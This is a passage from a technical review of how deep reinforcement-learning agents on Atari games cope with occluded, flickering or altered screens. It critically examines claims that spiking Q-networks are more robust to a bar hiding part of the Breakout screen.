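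Training against small perturbations has a related limit. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that Korkmaz found in 2023 that Atari agents trained this way were still sensitive to changes in certain directions, which do not depend on the individual policy. Sun and colleagues describe the corresponding attacks as simple transformations of the whole image, such as small rotations and shifts. A three-degree rotation moves edges across the frame and can change many pixels by far more than 1/255, though a person would recognise the scene at once.

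## Blank frames, hidden screen areas and altered scenes

Rotations, shifts, dropped frames, blocked views and colour changes can also occur without an attacker. When part of an image disappears, a policy can lose points for two reasons. The hidden part may contain information that the task requires. Even if it doesn't, the network may produce wrong outputs because an image with a gap is unlike any in its training.

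Suppose a blank bar covers the area just above the paddle in Breakout. Once the ball has been behind the bar for four frames, nothing in a DQN's input shows where it is, and more training cannot help. A policy that remembered where and at what angle the ball went behind the bar could still move the paddle to the right place.

If the bar instead covers a strip of bricks, a good policy should lose very little. The player needs to know where the ball is coming down, and seeing the bricks helps little with that. The bar also hides the ball while it is among the bricks, but the ball has to cross the open part of the screen on its way back. A trained DQN may still play badly, because the blank strip gives many of its units inputs that never occurred in training, and these units feed into the same Q-values as the ones that respond to the ball. Patel and colleagues place their bar at different positions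 on the Breakout screen, so it can do harm either by hiding information the player needs or by giving the network unfamiliar inputs.

One way to separate the two is to train another policy with the occlusion in place from the start. Let $J_{\text{full}}$ be the original policy's score with a full view, $J_{\text{occ}}$ its score under occlusion, and $J_{\text{re}}$ the score under occlusion of the policy that trained with it. Then

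$$J_{\text{full}}-J_{\text{occ}}=\underbrace{(J_{\text{full}}-J_{\text{re}})}_{\text{missing information}}+\underbrace{(J_{\text{re}}-J_{\text{occ}})}_{\text{unfamiliar images}}.$$

The labels are only approximate, because the additional policy may score badly for other reasons, such as too little training.

### Flickering screens

In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) blanked the whole screen at each time step with probability 0.5. A policy needs at least two clear frames to tell which way a ball is moving. The chance of having fewer than two clear frames is 5/16, or 31%, in a stack of four and 11/1,024, or about 1%, in a stack of ten.

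They replaced DQN's first fully connected layer with a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, which carries an internal state from one time step to the next and learns what to keep in it. This recurrent network receives one frame at a time, so it must combine the current frame with its internal state to represent the ball's direction. They trained it by propagating errors back through ten time steps. For flickering Pong, they compared it with a DQN that receives ten stacked frames, so both networks had access to the same history.

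In the table, each agent plays under the condition it trained on. The study gives no full-screen scores for Pong in this comparison.

| Game | DQN, full screen | DQN, flickering | Recurrent, full screen | Recurrent, flickering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1,070 | 1,010 | 1,020 | 1,032 |
| Beam Rider | 6,923 | 1,686 | 3,269 | 618 |
| Chopper Command | 1,460 | 1,450 | 2,070 | 1,330 |
| Frostbite | 519 | 436 | 2,875 | 414 |
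| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,363 | 1,824 | 2,048 | 1,739 |
| Pong | – | −9.9 | – | 12.1 |

On flickering Pong, the recurrent network comfortably beat the game's built-in opponent, while the DQN lost to it. The DQN did significantly better on flickering Beam Rider, and the other eight games Hausknecht and Stone tried showed no statistically significant difference. They conclude that an internal state works about as well as a stack of frames but has no systematic advantage.

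The effect of the flickering varied a lot between games. The DQN's score barely changed in Asteroids and Chopper Command, but it was 76% lower in Beam Rider. The recurrent network's score was 86% lower in Frostbite, though this may have little to do with missing information. Its high full-screen score came from a policy that reliably got past the first level. The network learned this policy only after about 12,000 episodes, and may never have learned it in the flickering run.

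Hausknecht and Stone also tested agents on flickering screens after training them on full ones, so the blank frames were unfamiliar as well as removing information. Both kinds of network lost much of their score, but the recurrent network kept a larger share at every level of flickering. The size of this advantage is hard to judge. The published figure averages the percentage of the original score over nine games, and negative original scores in two of them, Double Dunk and Ice Hockey, distort the percentage as they do the decay rate.

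In the opposite test, a recurrent network trained on flickering Pong improved steadily as the screen flickered less. It played almost perfectly when every frame was visible, so it had not come to depend on the flicker.

### Temporary blindness

Hausknecht and Stone's networks process a blank frame like any other input. Ordonez, Tromp and colleagues (2023), in *Lights out*, avoid this. When the observation is missing, their agent ignores the input and acts on an internal prediction. An encoder $g$ turns the last real observation into a hidden state, and an LSTM $f$ updates that state after each action:

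$$h_0=g(s_t),\qquad h_{k+1}=f(h_k,a_{t+k}).$$

From each hidden state, the network estimates the reward just received and the value $v$ of what follows. Training takes stretches of $N$ steps from recorded play and minimises

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(v(h_n)-y(s_{t+n})\big)^2,$$

together with the errors in the predicted rewards. The target $y(s_{t+n})$ is the value that a slowly updated copy of the network computes from the real observation at that step. The loss therefore trains the network to reach the same value estimate after $n$ blind steps as it would with a fresh observation.

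The tasks were small grid mazes in which the agent observed only its position. In one maze, the shortest route had 34 steps and crossed three masked areas. The best paths through these areas took six to eight steps. Agents trained with $N$ below 4 never reached the goal within the time limit. The others all reached it at some point, but only those with $N=7$ came close to the shortest route.

In another maze, with a 40-step zigzag route, Ordonez and colleagues extended the mask one square at a time. With $N$ between 4 and 10, some agents completed the entire route without observations. Blind performance fell quickly above $N=10$, but these agents also failed in the unmasked maze, so the drop can't be attributed to missing observations. Including blind stretches in the recorded play made no clear difference. Each result averages only three training runs, which varied widely, and Ordonez and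 colleagues warn against firm conclusions about how the longest solvable mask depends on $N$.

Forty steps is a long time to act blind, but this task is unusually forgiving because the start, the walls and the goal never move. The agent can succeed by repeating a fixed sequence of actions, much as the Brute did on the deterministic Atari platform. A ball's path in Breakout is also predictable for a while after it disappears, but enemies in Seaquest appear at random, so earlier frames can't be used to predict where a new one will be. The experiment also tests only memory, because the program switches to the internal prediction whenever the agent enters a masked area, and the network never has to process a damaged observation. An agent playing a game with a bar across the screen would first have to detect that part of the image was unreliable.

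### Learning from a demonstrator with a fuller view

Part of the screen can also stay hidden for the whole game. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) masked areas of the screen in twelve Atari games. Their learners trained on the play of a demonstrator, a larger network that received the full screen.

In Pong, the mask covers the score and the opponent. The demonstrator tends to aim at the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner and can't return the ball, so in the masked recordings, central shots seem to win points wherever the opponent is. The opponent's position is an unobserved confounder because it affects both the demonstrator's action and the outcome but is hidden from the learner.

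Their algorithm, Causal-DQN, compensates by being pessimistic about actions the demonstrator did not take. In state $s$, the training target for an action $x$ is

$$w(x)=\begin{cases}r+\gamma\max_{x'}Q(s',x') & \text{if the demonstrator took } x\\[2pt] a+\gamma\min_{\tilde s}\max_{x'}Q(\tilde s,x') & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $a$ is the lowest possible reward and $\tilde s$ ranges over a random sample of states. Take an invented example with two actions, each of which led to a return of 10 whenever the demonstrator chose it, and a worst case worth 0. If the demonstrator chose one of them 90% of the time and the other 10%, their values average out at 9 and 1. The method therefore pushes the learner towards the demonstrator's usual actions.

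Causal-DQN averaged 21.0 points in masked Pong, compared with the demonstrator's 20.8, so a policy does not need to see the opponent to win. In Boxing, where the mask covers the right half of the arena, it scored 71.5, compared with the demonstrator's 89.0. It beat the demonstrator in seven of the twelve games. An ordinary DQN that played the masked games itself scored −20.8 in Pong and −0.6 in Boxing, about the same as random play.

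However, this failure is weak evidence about occlusion. In Breakout, the mask covers only the score and the remaining lives, leaving the ball, paddle and bricks visible, yet the DQN scored 2.2, close to the 1.7 of random play. All the learners trained for one million steps, and Li and colleagues note that a DQN playing the masked games usually starts to improve after three million. An LSTM version that learned from the demonstrator did little better, scoring 4.9 in Breakout and −20.4 in Pong, so memory did not make up for the short training. The main comparison also lacks an agent that simply imitates the demonstrator, which would show how much of Causal-DQN's advantage comes from handling the confounder and how much from copying a good player.

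### Altered scenes with nothing hidden

A policy can fail on an unfamiliar scene even when everything is in view. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in Amidar, a game in which the player fills in the line segments of a grid by travelling along them while avoiding five enemies. They wrote their own version of the game, which lets a researcher set its state directly.

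They distinguish states that the agent encounters under its own policy, states it could reach by acting differently, and valid states that no sequence of actions can produce from the usual start. To reach the second kind, a researcher can insert random actions, or let a person or another agent play for a while before handing control to the agent being tested. To produce the third kind, the researcher has to change the game itself.

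In their opening example, the agent started from its usual position, but one line segment was already filled in, which brought it slightly closer to completing the level. Its total reward still fell by an order of magnitude. No attacker had searched for this change, and the image showed the game correctly. But the agent had trained from a single deterministic starting state, so it had little need to learn more than one good route.

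Random variation during training does not remove the problem. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) altered the original Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory during play. The agents in the 2025 study trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions, which randomly repeat the previous action, but still failed on many alterations that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged.

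Delfosse and colleagues used PPO agents with 10 million frames of training, and report all three scores needed to separate missing information from unfamiliarity.

| Alteration | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on altered game | Trained and tested on altered game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
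| Boxing: player can punch with only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Freeway: all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies or falling coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |

In the first four games, agents trained on the altered version did about as well as the original agents did on the original game, so almost all of the original agents' loss came from unfamiliarity with the changes. In Kangaroo, even the agents trained on the altered version scored zero, although people averaged 12,200. Without the enemies, agents can no longer earn points by punching them, and the PPO agents had not learned to reach the young kangaroo at the top of the level. Their zero score is therefore weak evidence of how well they could interpret the screen.

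In Pong, an agent can learn to position itself by the opponent's paddle, which explains the result. The game moves that paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good indication of the ball's height. When the opponent stops moving, its position becomes misleading, even though the ball is still visible. Maps of the important image areas don't reveal this habit, because they highlight the ball and both paddles whether or not the agent has it. Li and colleagues' learner could not have acquired the habit, because it trained with the opponent hidden.

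Blüml and colleagues tested six pixel-based algorithms on 17 games. The table shows three of the algorithms. IMPALA, like PPO, learns action probabilities, and it gathers experience from many copies of the game. Each score is the mean of the middle half of the results.

| Game and alteration | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, original | 123 | 391 | 303 |
| Breakout, all bricks red | 144 | 413 | 247 |
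| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 4 | 4 | 76 |
| Pong, original | 19 | 18 | 9 |
| Pong, opponent still while the ball approaches the agent | −15 | −15 | 6 |
| Space Invaders, original | 4,173 | 1,406 | 11,514 |
| Space Invaders, shields one pixel to the right | 1,314 | 1,533 | 10,415 |
| Space Invaders, shields three pixels to the right | 475 | 1,158 | 8,252 |

These agents normally receive grey images, so a new colour reaches the network as a change in brightness. Recolouring the bricks did not measurably change the DQN's score, but recolouring the paddle and ball reduced it from 123 to 4. IMPALA still scored 76 with the same colours, so the ball was evidently visible. The DQN did almost as badly as if the ball had disappeared, so a low score alone can't show whether a policy lacked information or misread an unfamiliar image.

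Changing the bricks can lower a network's score. With red bricks, the score of i-DQN, a more recent variant of DQN, fell from 259 to 103. A bar over the bricks could therefore hurt one network's score and barely affect another's.

To check that their alterations do not make the games harder, Blüml and colleagues recruited more than 120 people, each of whom played one of 15 games. After 10 to 15 minutes of practice, they played the original for 15 minutes and then the altered version for 15 minutes. Average scores rose in 13 games and fell in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. Part of the rise may be due to practice, because the altered version always came last. People could also keep learning, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. The study supports the claim that most of these alterations are easy for people to handle, but it doesn't compare people and agents exactly.

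Giving the agent a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels removes most of the sensitivity to colour, but Blüml and colleagues found that such agents still performed much worse under most gameplay changes. An agent can learn to follow the opponent's paddle from a list of coordinates just as well as from an image.

### Remedies, and what spikes could add

Memory helps when the missing information appeared earlier or can be inferred from something that did. It can make up for a few blank frames in Pong, but not for failing to see an enemy that appeared behind the bar. It also doesn't correct a network that misreads a recoloured ball.

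Training on varied images is the better-supported remedy for unfamiliar ones, but the images must vary in a way that makes the misleading clue unreliable. Delfosse and colleagues trained their agents on the exact alteration they later faced, so the results do not show that the agents would cope with a different one. They also point to CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels automatically. Agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin, because doing either led to the reward during training. More levels of the same kind would not have corrected this. Similarly, Pong agents would need to train on games in which the opponent's paddle does not follow the ball.

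Spiking units have a form of memory because their voltage persists from one simulation step to the next. If the program resets the voltages before each new stack of frames, nothing carries over to help with blank frames. Without a reset, a leaky unit still loses its charge quickly. With τ = 2, the charge halves at every step without input, so only 1/256 is left after eight steps. An integrate-and-fire unit keeps its charge until it fires, but the charge is a running total and may not preserve where the ball was. A slower leak or recurrent connections could store more, but a standard network can also be given memory with an LSTM.

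Spikes are less likely to help with unfamiliar images, because a firing threshold can block small disturbances, but a blank bar or a recoloured ball changes pixels by a large amount. Conversion also copies the weights, so the converted network keeps any reliance on the opponent's paddle. The better it approximates the original, the more closely it should reproduce the original's mistakes on altered frames. If it plays better on those frames, the advantage must come from inexact copying, such as the rounding of firing rates or the choice of scaling factors.

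Training a spiking network directly can produce different weights, and so different mistakes. But it uses the same unaltered games, where the opponent's paddle is just as good a clue. Standard networks already differ widely on the same alteration, scoring 4 and 76 points in recoloured Breakout. To isolate the effect of spikes, a comparison therefore has to keep the architecture and the training the same.

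## The occluded Breakout screen: a converted spiking network and its original

Patel and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to play Breakout and copied its weights into a spiking network, so the two had the same architecture and training. Both networks then played while a bar hid part of the screen. The 2019 paper on this experiment is the main source of the claim that spiking policies cope better with occlusion than standard ones.

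### One image and one hidden layer

The small network receives a single 80 × 80 image instead of a stack of four. Patel and colleagues cropped off the score and the number of remaining lives, shrank the rest of the frame, and merged the four latest frames in one of two ways. For the binary version, they subtracted the previous frame from each frame, set negative differences to zero and added up the last four results. This image contains the ball's recent positions but not their order, so the network cannot tell which way the ball is going. For the greyscale version, they gave newer frames more weight:

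$$S_t=F_t+0.75\,F_{t-1}+0.5\,F_{t-2}+0.25\,F_{t-3}.$$

A moving ball now leaves a trail that fades towards its older positions, so a single image shows its direction. Anything that stays still appears 2.5 times as bright as it does in a single frame.

The paper defines $F_t$ only as the frame at time $t$, so it is unclear whether the greyscale version starts from whole frames or from the difference images used in the binary version. The brick wall disappears in a difference image, because an intact brick leaves no difference and a destroyed one leaves a negative difference. Which input was used therefore affects how to interpret the results for bars over the wall.

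Each of the 6,400 pixels connects to each of 1,000 hidden units, and these connect to four outputs, one for each action in Breakout (left, right, stay and fire). That makes about 6.4 million weights, almost four times as many as in the full-size DQN, the convolutional network that Mnih's group published in 2015. A convolutional filter applies what it learns about the ball across the whole image, but here every pixel has its own weights, so the network has to learn about the ball separately at each position. Patel and colleagues trained it with the DQN algorithm for 30,000 games.

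### Two scaling factors chosen by playing

They then replaced the ReLUs with spiking units and ran the spiking network for 500 simulation steps on every input. The firing rates of the four output units served as Q-values. One version used LIF units. Another used stochastic LIF units, which can also fire below the threshold, with a probability that falls as the voltage gets further from it:

$$P(\text{spike})=e^{\,v-v_{\text{th}}}\quad\text{for } v<v_{\text{th}}.$$

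One unit of voltage below the threshold, this probability is 37%. Two units below, it is 14%.

The conversion requires a scaling factor for each of the two layers of weights. Larger factors make the units fire more. In 2017, Rueckauer and colleagues published a method that sets such factors so that the spiking outputs come close to the ReLU outputs. Patel and colleagues got much better play by choosing the factors with particle swarm optimisation, a search in which each candidate moves towards the best values that it and the others have found so far. Their swarm had 13 candidates, each a pair of scaling factors. They rated each candidate by the spiking network's average reward over 100 games with those factors.

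So the search optimized the spiking network for game score rather than for fidelity to the ReLU network. Patel and colleagues write that "PSO acts as a training algorithm for the SNN".

The table gives the clean scores with greyscale input, as averages over 100 games with their standard deviations. Random play averaged 1.27 points.

| Choice of action | ReLU | LIF | Stochastic LIF |
|---|---|---|---|
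| 5% random actions | 6.55 ± 1.53 | 7.28 ± 1.79 | 7.5 ± 2.16 |
| Greedy | 9.32 ± 0.63 | 10.05 ± 0.68 | 8.0 ± 2.37 |

With 5% random actions, the LIF network scored 0.73 points more than its original. The difference is about three standard errors, so ordinary chance is unlikely to explain it, but the search makes the comparison uneven. The paper's table lists the best performance achieved for each network, and if those scores come from the same games the search used to choose its winner, the winner's average is too high. Among 13 equally good candidates, the best average over 100 games would exceed the true value by about 0.3 points through luck alone, and a search with several rounds would add more. The advantage also depends on the conditions, since with binary input and greedy play the LIF network scored 5.25 and the ReLU network 6.0.

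All of these agents play badly. A game has five lives and every brick is worth at least one point, so an agent that averages 6.55 points breaks at most about 1.3 bricks per life. Full-size DQNs score in the hundreds.

### A bar at 77 heights

Patel and colleagues tested occlusion by hiding a horizontal strip three pixels thick across the full width of the image, or 240 of the 6,400 pixels (3.75%). The strip stayed at one height for a whole game. They started at the bottom of the screen and moved it up one pixel at a time through 77 positions. Each network played 100 games at every position, with greyscale input and 5% random actions. The published results compare the ReLU network with the LIF network and leave out the stochastic version.

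In the main text, Patel and colleagues plot the scores as two curves and mark two zones, A near the paddle and B over the brick wall. The ReLU network's score fell drastically when the bar was in zone A and dropped sharply at some positions in zone B. The LIF network lost much less around zone A, showed no significant loss once the bar had cleared the paddle, and had no sudden drops in zone B.

If the standard deviation is similar to that of the clean games, an average over 100 games has a standard error of about 0.15 points. The ReLU network's collapses in the two zones are therefore very unlikely to be noise, and they are the main evidence for the LIF network's robustness. The rest of the curve is weaker evidence. The LIF network scored higher at most positions, but it already scored 0.73 points more with nothing hidden, so it would have had the same lead if the bar had affected neither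 network.

In zone A, the bar is as thick as the paddle and can hide all of it, or hide the ball shortly before it reaches the paddle. The spiking network is missing these pixels too, so if it still scores well there, its policy must rely less on seeing the paddle or choose less harmful actions when the paddle is hidden.

Zone B is more puzzling, because a player doesn't need to see much of the wall. Patel and colleagues suggest that because the score changes when the ball hits a brick, the largest training errors occur then, and the network learns to respond strongly to this part of the image.

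Another explanation is possible if the input contains whole frames. An agent that breaks so few bricks sees an almost intact wall in nearly every image. The wall therefore adds a roughly constant amount to each hidden unit's input, and training fits the other weights around it. A bar across the wall changes this amount in every state. Because the gaps between a Q-network's action values are often small, the change could make the network choose the same action for most of the game, for example one that sends the paddle into a corner and keeps it there. If the input contains difference images instead, the wall is already invisible, and the bar can only hide the ball among the bricks. Counting the actions each network chose under each bar would help decide between these explanations, but the paper reports only scores.

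A bar between the two zones is probably a mild test for any network if the bar is black. Breakout has a black background, so a black bar in the empty middle of the screen changes the input only while the ball or its trail is behind it. The paper does not give the bar's brightness. A white or grey bar would be quite a different test, because it would add a bright stripe to every image.

An earlier manuscript by Patel and colleagues drew broader conclusions from the same clean scores and the same bar test, including that spiking networks are "robust to attacks and perturbations in the input", although no one had attacked the networks with computed perturbations. The preprint's title at first included "ATARI games". The version published in *Neural Networks* has "Atari Breakout game" in its title, and its more cautious conclusion is limited to occlusion. Later summaries tend to return to the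 broad wording. *Human-Level Control through Directly-Trained Deep Spiking Q-Networks* (2022), for instance, credits the conversion work with showing that the spiking network is more robust to input perturbations, without mentioning that the perturbation was a bar in one game.

### Do spikes ignore small changes?

Patel and colleagues suggest that the spiking network may be more robust because small changes don't affect its binary spikes. Whether small changes affect a unit's spikes depends mostly on whether the unit leaks.

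For a unit without a leak, the answer comes from the theory of conversion, which Tan, Patel and Kozma (2020), in *Strategy and Benchmark for Converting Deep Q-Networks to Event-Driven Spiking Neural Networks*, work out for integrate-and-fire units with a subtractive reset. Adding up the inputs and resets over $T$ steps and dividing by $T$ gives the firing rates of layer $l$:

$$r_l=\frac{W_l\,r_{l-1}+b_l-V_l(T)/T}{V_{\text{th}}},$$

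where $W_l$ and $b_l$ are the layer's weights and biases. Apart from the last term, this is the sum that a ReLU unit computes. $V_l(T)$ is the voltage left over at the end, charge that the unit has collected but not yet turned into a spike. With a steady positive input within the unit's range it lies between zero and the threshold, so the firing rate falls short of the ReLU value by less than $1/T$. Over 500 steps this is 0.002 of the unit's range, about half of one grey level in an 8-bit image. Each spike is all-or-nothing, but a count of 500 possible spikes is a fairly precise number.

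A leaky unit, by contrast, does not spike on a steady input below its threshold, whether it runs for 500 steps or 5,000. The table compares the three kinds of unit on invented steady inputs. Both spiking units have a threshold of 1 and run for 500 steps, and the leaky one has τ = 2 and resets to zero.

| Input before and after a disturbance | ReLU output | Spikes, no leak | Spikes, leaky |
|---|---|---|---|
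| 0.300 → 0.304 | 0.300 → 0.304 | 150 → 152 | 0 → 0 |
| 0.30 → 0.90 | 0.30 → 0.90 | 150 → 450 | 0 → 0 |
| 0.95 → 1.05 | 0.95 → 1.05 | 475 → 500 | 0 → 100 |
| 1.20 → 1.30 | 1.20 → 1.30 | 500 → 500 | 166 → 166 |

The non-leaky unit responds to even the tiny change in the first row. The leaky unit does not respond when its input triples in the second row, but it goes from 0 to 100 spikes in the third, where the input rises by only about a tenth. So the leak creates a dead zone below the threshold and an abrupt jump in output at its edge. Whether this makes a network more or less stable depends on where its units' inputs usually lie.

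The network in the bar test had leaky units, so a dead zone may well have played a part. The width of that zone depended on how the first layer's weights were scaled. If they are multiplied by a factor $s$, a steady input of $u$ in the ReLU network becomes $su$ in the spiking one, and the unit stays silent whenever $u<V_{\text{th}}/s$. The search for $s$ therefore also determined how strong an input had to be to make the hidden units spike.

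A bar, however, can greatly change the input of all 1,000 hidden units at once. The upper end of a spiking unit's range may then matter more than the lower end, because the unit can fire at most once per step, while a ReLU has no maximum. If the covered bricks had been lowering a unit's input through negative weights, that input jumps when they disappear. A ReLU passes the whole jump on to the Q-values, but a spiking unit stops at its highest rate, as the non-leaky one does in the last row of the table. This ceiling might protect a policy from a few badly disturbed units, but a programmer can also add a ceiling or a dead zone to a standard unit with one line of code.

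### Tuning that the original network could not have

The search over scaling factors affects only one side of the comparison. Write the small ReLU network without biases as $Q(x)=W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)$, and multiply its two layers by positive factors $s_1$ and $s_2$. A ReLU scales with its input, so

$$Q'(x)=s_2W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s_1W_1x)=s_1s_2\,W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)=s_1s_2\,Q(x).$$

In the ReLU network, scaling the weights by $s_1$ and $s_2$ multiplies all four Q-values by the same factor, so the action with the highest value stays the same for every image, including one with a bar across it. A swarm search over $s_1$ and $s_2$ would find the same policy everywhere. In the spiking network, the threshold stays fixed while the weights change, so each pair of factors gives a different policy, and the search can keep the one that plays best.

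Patel and colleagues do not mention bias terms in their small network. If it had biases and the search scaled only the weights, the same scaling would also have changed the ReLU policy, so the search could have been run on both networks. Either way, only the spiking network had an additional round of optimisation on the game score.

The search used games without a bar, so it could not have picked factors specifically for occlusion. But it could still have picked factors for some other quality that also helps under occlusion. The 5% of random actions regularly put the agent in positions it would not have chosen, and factors that score well in such games may make the policy harder to disrupt. Patel and colleagues themselves name the optimised conversion as a second reason for the robustness.

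To find out whether spikes are necessary, one would need a standard network that has the same advantages. It could keep the trained weights and replace each ReLU with a unit that has a threshold θ and a ceiling $c$:

$$h(u)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } u<\theta\\ \min(u,c) & \text{if } u\ge\theta.\end{cases}$$

The same swarm could tune this network's two free numbers on the same number of games. If the network then kept its score with the bar in place, a dead zone, a ceiling and some tuning would be enough to explain the result. If its score collapsed in zones A and B, as the ReLU network's did, the explanation would more likely lie in the spikes, for instance in their timing or the coarse steps of a leaky unit's firing rate. The experiment would take little compute, because a standard network needs one pass per image where the spiking network needs 500 steps. Patel and colleagues did not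 include such a network.

They could also have tested a spiking network with scaling factors set by Rueckauer's method, which does not use game scores. Running it with the same bars covering the screen would have shown how much of the robustness remains without the search.

The results also come from one game and, as far as the paper describes, one trained network with this input. The ReLU network's weak spots may be specific to its weights. A network trained from a different random start might collapse at different heights, or hardly at all, in which case a spiking copy would have less to improve on. The 7,700 games per network make each point on the curves precise, but they all test the same weights.

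### What conversion does to a full-size DQN

The following year Tan and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the Breakout paper, converted full-size DQNs for 17 Atari games to spiking networks. They did not test occlusion or any other disturbance of the image, and the "robust" in their "robust firing rate" method refers to conversion errors. Their results show how far a converted policy departs from its original even on clean frames.

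Three errors remain in a non-leaky network with subtractive resets. The firing rate is rounded, as described above. It also has a ceiling, so Tan and colleagues scale each layer by a typical large activation $\lambda_l$, following Rueckauer's group:

$$W_l\rightarrow\frac{\lambda_{l-1}}{\lambda_l}W_l,\qquad b_l\rightarrow\frac{b_l}{\lambda_l}.$$

If $\lambda_l$ is the layer's largest activation in a sample of up to 15,000 frames, no activation in the sample is capped. But a few extreme values can make $\lambda_l$ so large that ordinary activations are scaled close to zero and their units rarely fire. A lower $\lambda_l$, such as the 99.9th percentile, makes the units fire more often but caps the top 0.1% of activations.

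The third error comes from the order in which spikes arrive. If a unit with a threshold of 1 receives +1 for four steps and then −1 for six, its total input is −2, so a ReLU would output zero. The spiking unit fires in each of the first four steps, and the later negative input cannot cancel those spikes, so its firing rate over the ten steps is 0.4. In a deep network the timing of spikes varies from layer to layer, and Tan and colleagues show that the firing rate can be above or below the value it should represent.

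Even small errors at the output can change which action the network chooses. Suppose the two best actions have scaled Q-values of 0.6012 and 0.6004. Over 500 steps, both output units fire 300 times, so their spike counts are equal. But the first unit has leftover voltage worth 0.6 of a spike, and the second has 0.2. Tan and colleagues therefore add the leftover voltage to the spike count in the last layer. In Crazy Climber, with scaling at the 99.99th percentile, this raised the share of frames on which the spiking network chose the same action as the DQN from 45.3% to 82.5%. In Breakout, however, the share fell from 89.8% to 82.9% with the same scaling.

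They call this agreement the conversion rate, and they measured it by feeding each frame to both networks while the spiking network controlled the game. The table shows six of the 17 games, with scores averaged over 50 plays and the agreement in brackets.

| Game | DQN | Spiking, scaled at 99.9th percentile | Spiking, scaled at 99.99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 311.9 | 286.7 (87.0%) | 268.2 (82.9%) |
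| Pong | 19.9 | 19.4 (63.9%) | 19.8 (85.8%) |
| Boxing | 80.0 | 78.0 (57.2%) | 75.5 (85.8%) |
| Krull | 3,389 | 4,128 (66.2%) | 3,697 (80.9%) |
| Star Gunner | 57,783 | 54,692 (71.6%) | 30,580 (42.7%) |
| Video Pinball | 69,544 | 74,012 (61.0%) | 8 (42.7%) |

A converted policy can choose a different action from its original on more than a third of frames and still play about as well. In Pong, its score fell by half a point. Tan and colleagues attribute this to small action gaps, because conversion errors mostly swap actions with nearly equal Q-values and the second-best action is usually good enough. The converted network is still a noticeably different policy, even though its weights are the same up to scaling, so comparing the two is less like-for-like than the shared weights suggest.

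The scaling alone can determine whether the agent plays at all. In Video Pinball, moving from the 99.9th to the 99.99th percentile cut the average score from 74,012 to 8. Tan and colleagues chose the better of the two percentiles for each game, and the spiking networks then scored between 92% and 122% of what the DQNs did. This search was much smaller than the one on the shallow network, but it still shows that scaling can greatly affect a spiking network's play, even though it has no effect on which action a ReLU network chooses.

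In Krull the spiking network beat its original by 22%, a difference well beyond chance, and the less faithful of the two conversions scored higher. The paper reports a significant difference in only one other game, Star Gunner, where the DQN did better (p = 0.038), but an ordinary t-test on the published averages and standard deviations gives about 0.09. Krull is therefore the only clear case in which conversion changed the score, and none of its input was hidden or noisy. An inexact copy can happen to play better than its original, so the small Breakout network's higher score on clean input is not in itself evidence that spiking networks handle difficult input well.

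Longer simulations made the copies more faithful, with diminishing returns. In Breakout and James Bond, 100 steps were enough for good play despite low agreement with the originals, while Star Gunner and Video Pinball needed more. Varying the number of steps under occlusion would also help identify the source of the robustness. Robustness from rounding errors in a non-leaky network should fade as steps increase and the copy approaches the original, whereas robustness from a leaky unit's dead zone should change little.

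### The test that is still missing

Patel and colleagues also converted a full-size DQN for Breakout and found no significant loss in score over 100 games. They left testing its robustness to future research.

The large network differs from the small one in its units and tuning as well as its depth. Its units are non-leaky and reset by subtraction, so any steady positive input eventually makes them spike. Rueckauer's method set its scaling factors without a search on the game score. Tan and colleagues report that the swarm search fails on deep Q-networks because the search space is too large. The large network therefore lacks both the leak and the score-based tuning, which are two of the most likely reasons for the small network's robustness. A faithful copy of this kind should fail when the same bars cover the screen as make its original fail. If it didn't, that would be better evidence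 that spikes help than the published test, because neither the leak nor the tuning could explain it.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the bar test on a full-size network. One group that tried spiking Q-networks on control tasks outside Atari reports that it did not see the added robustness. Most later work on Atari trains the spiking network directly, which avoids conversion errors but gives up the shared weights that made the Breakout comparison attractive.

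## Spiking Q-networks trained directly and attacked on 17 Atari games

In 2022, Chen and colleagues trained a DQN and a spiking Q-network separately on each of the 17 Atari games that Tan and colleagues had used for conversion, then attacked both with FGSM. Patel and colleagues had hidden part of the screen but had not computed a perturbation against their networks. The spiking network kept a larger share of its score in every game where the two can be compared. This is the most direct published evidence that a spiking policy can resist an adversarial attack on Atari, but the result depends on how well the attack worked against each network.

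### Reading Q-values from a voltage

Chen and colleagues modelled their non-firing output units on nerve cells in insects that pass on a graded voltage instead of pulses. The rest of the network has LIF units where a DQN has ReLUs. With a resting voltage of zero, the voltage of an output unit after $t$ steps is

$$V_t=\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\Big(1-\frac{1}{\tau}\Big)^{t-k}X_k,\qquad Q(s,a)=\max_{1\le t\le T}V_t^{(a)},$$

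where $X_k$ is the weighted sum of the pulses that arrive at step $k$. Recent pulses count more than old ones because the charge leaks away.

Suppose that τ is 2 and that pulses worth 0.8 each arrive at steps 3, 4 and 7. The voltage rises to 0.4 and then 0.6, decays to 0.15, and rises again to 0.475. The Q-value is the peak, 0.6. If the third pulse arrived at step 5 instead, the peak would be 0.7, with the same number of pulses. Without the third pulse, the peak would still be 0.6. The Q-value therefore depends on the timing of the pulses, and it can take far more than nine values in eight steps. A late pulse that does not produce a new peak has no effect on it.

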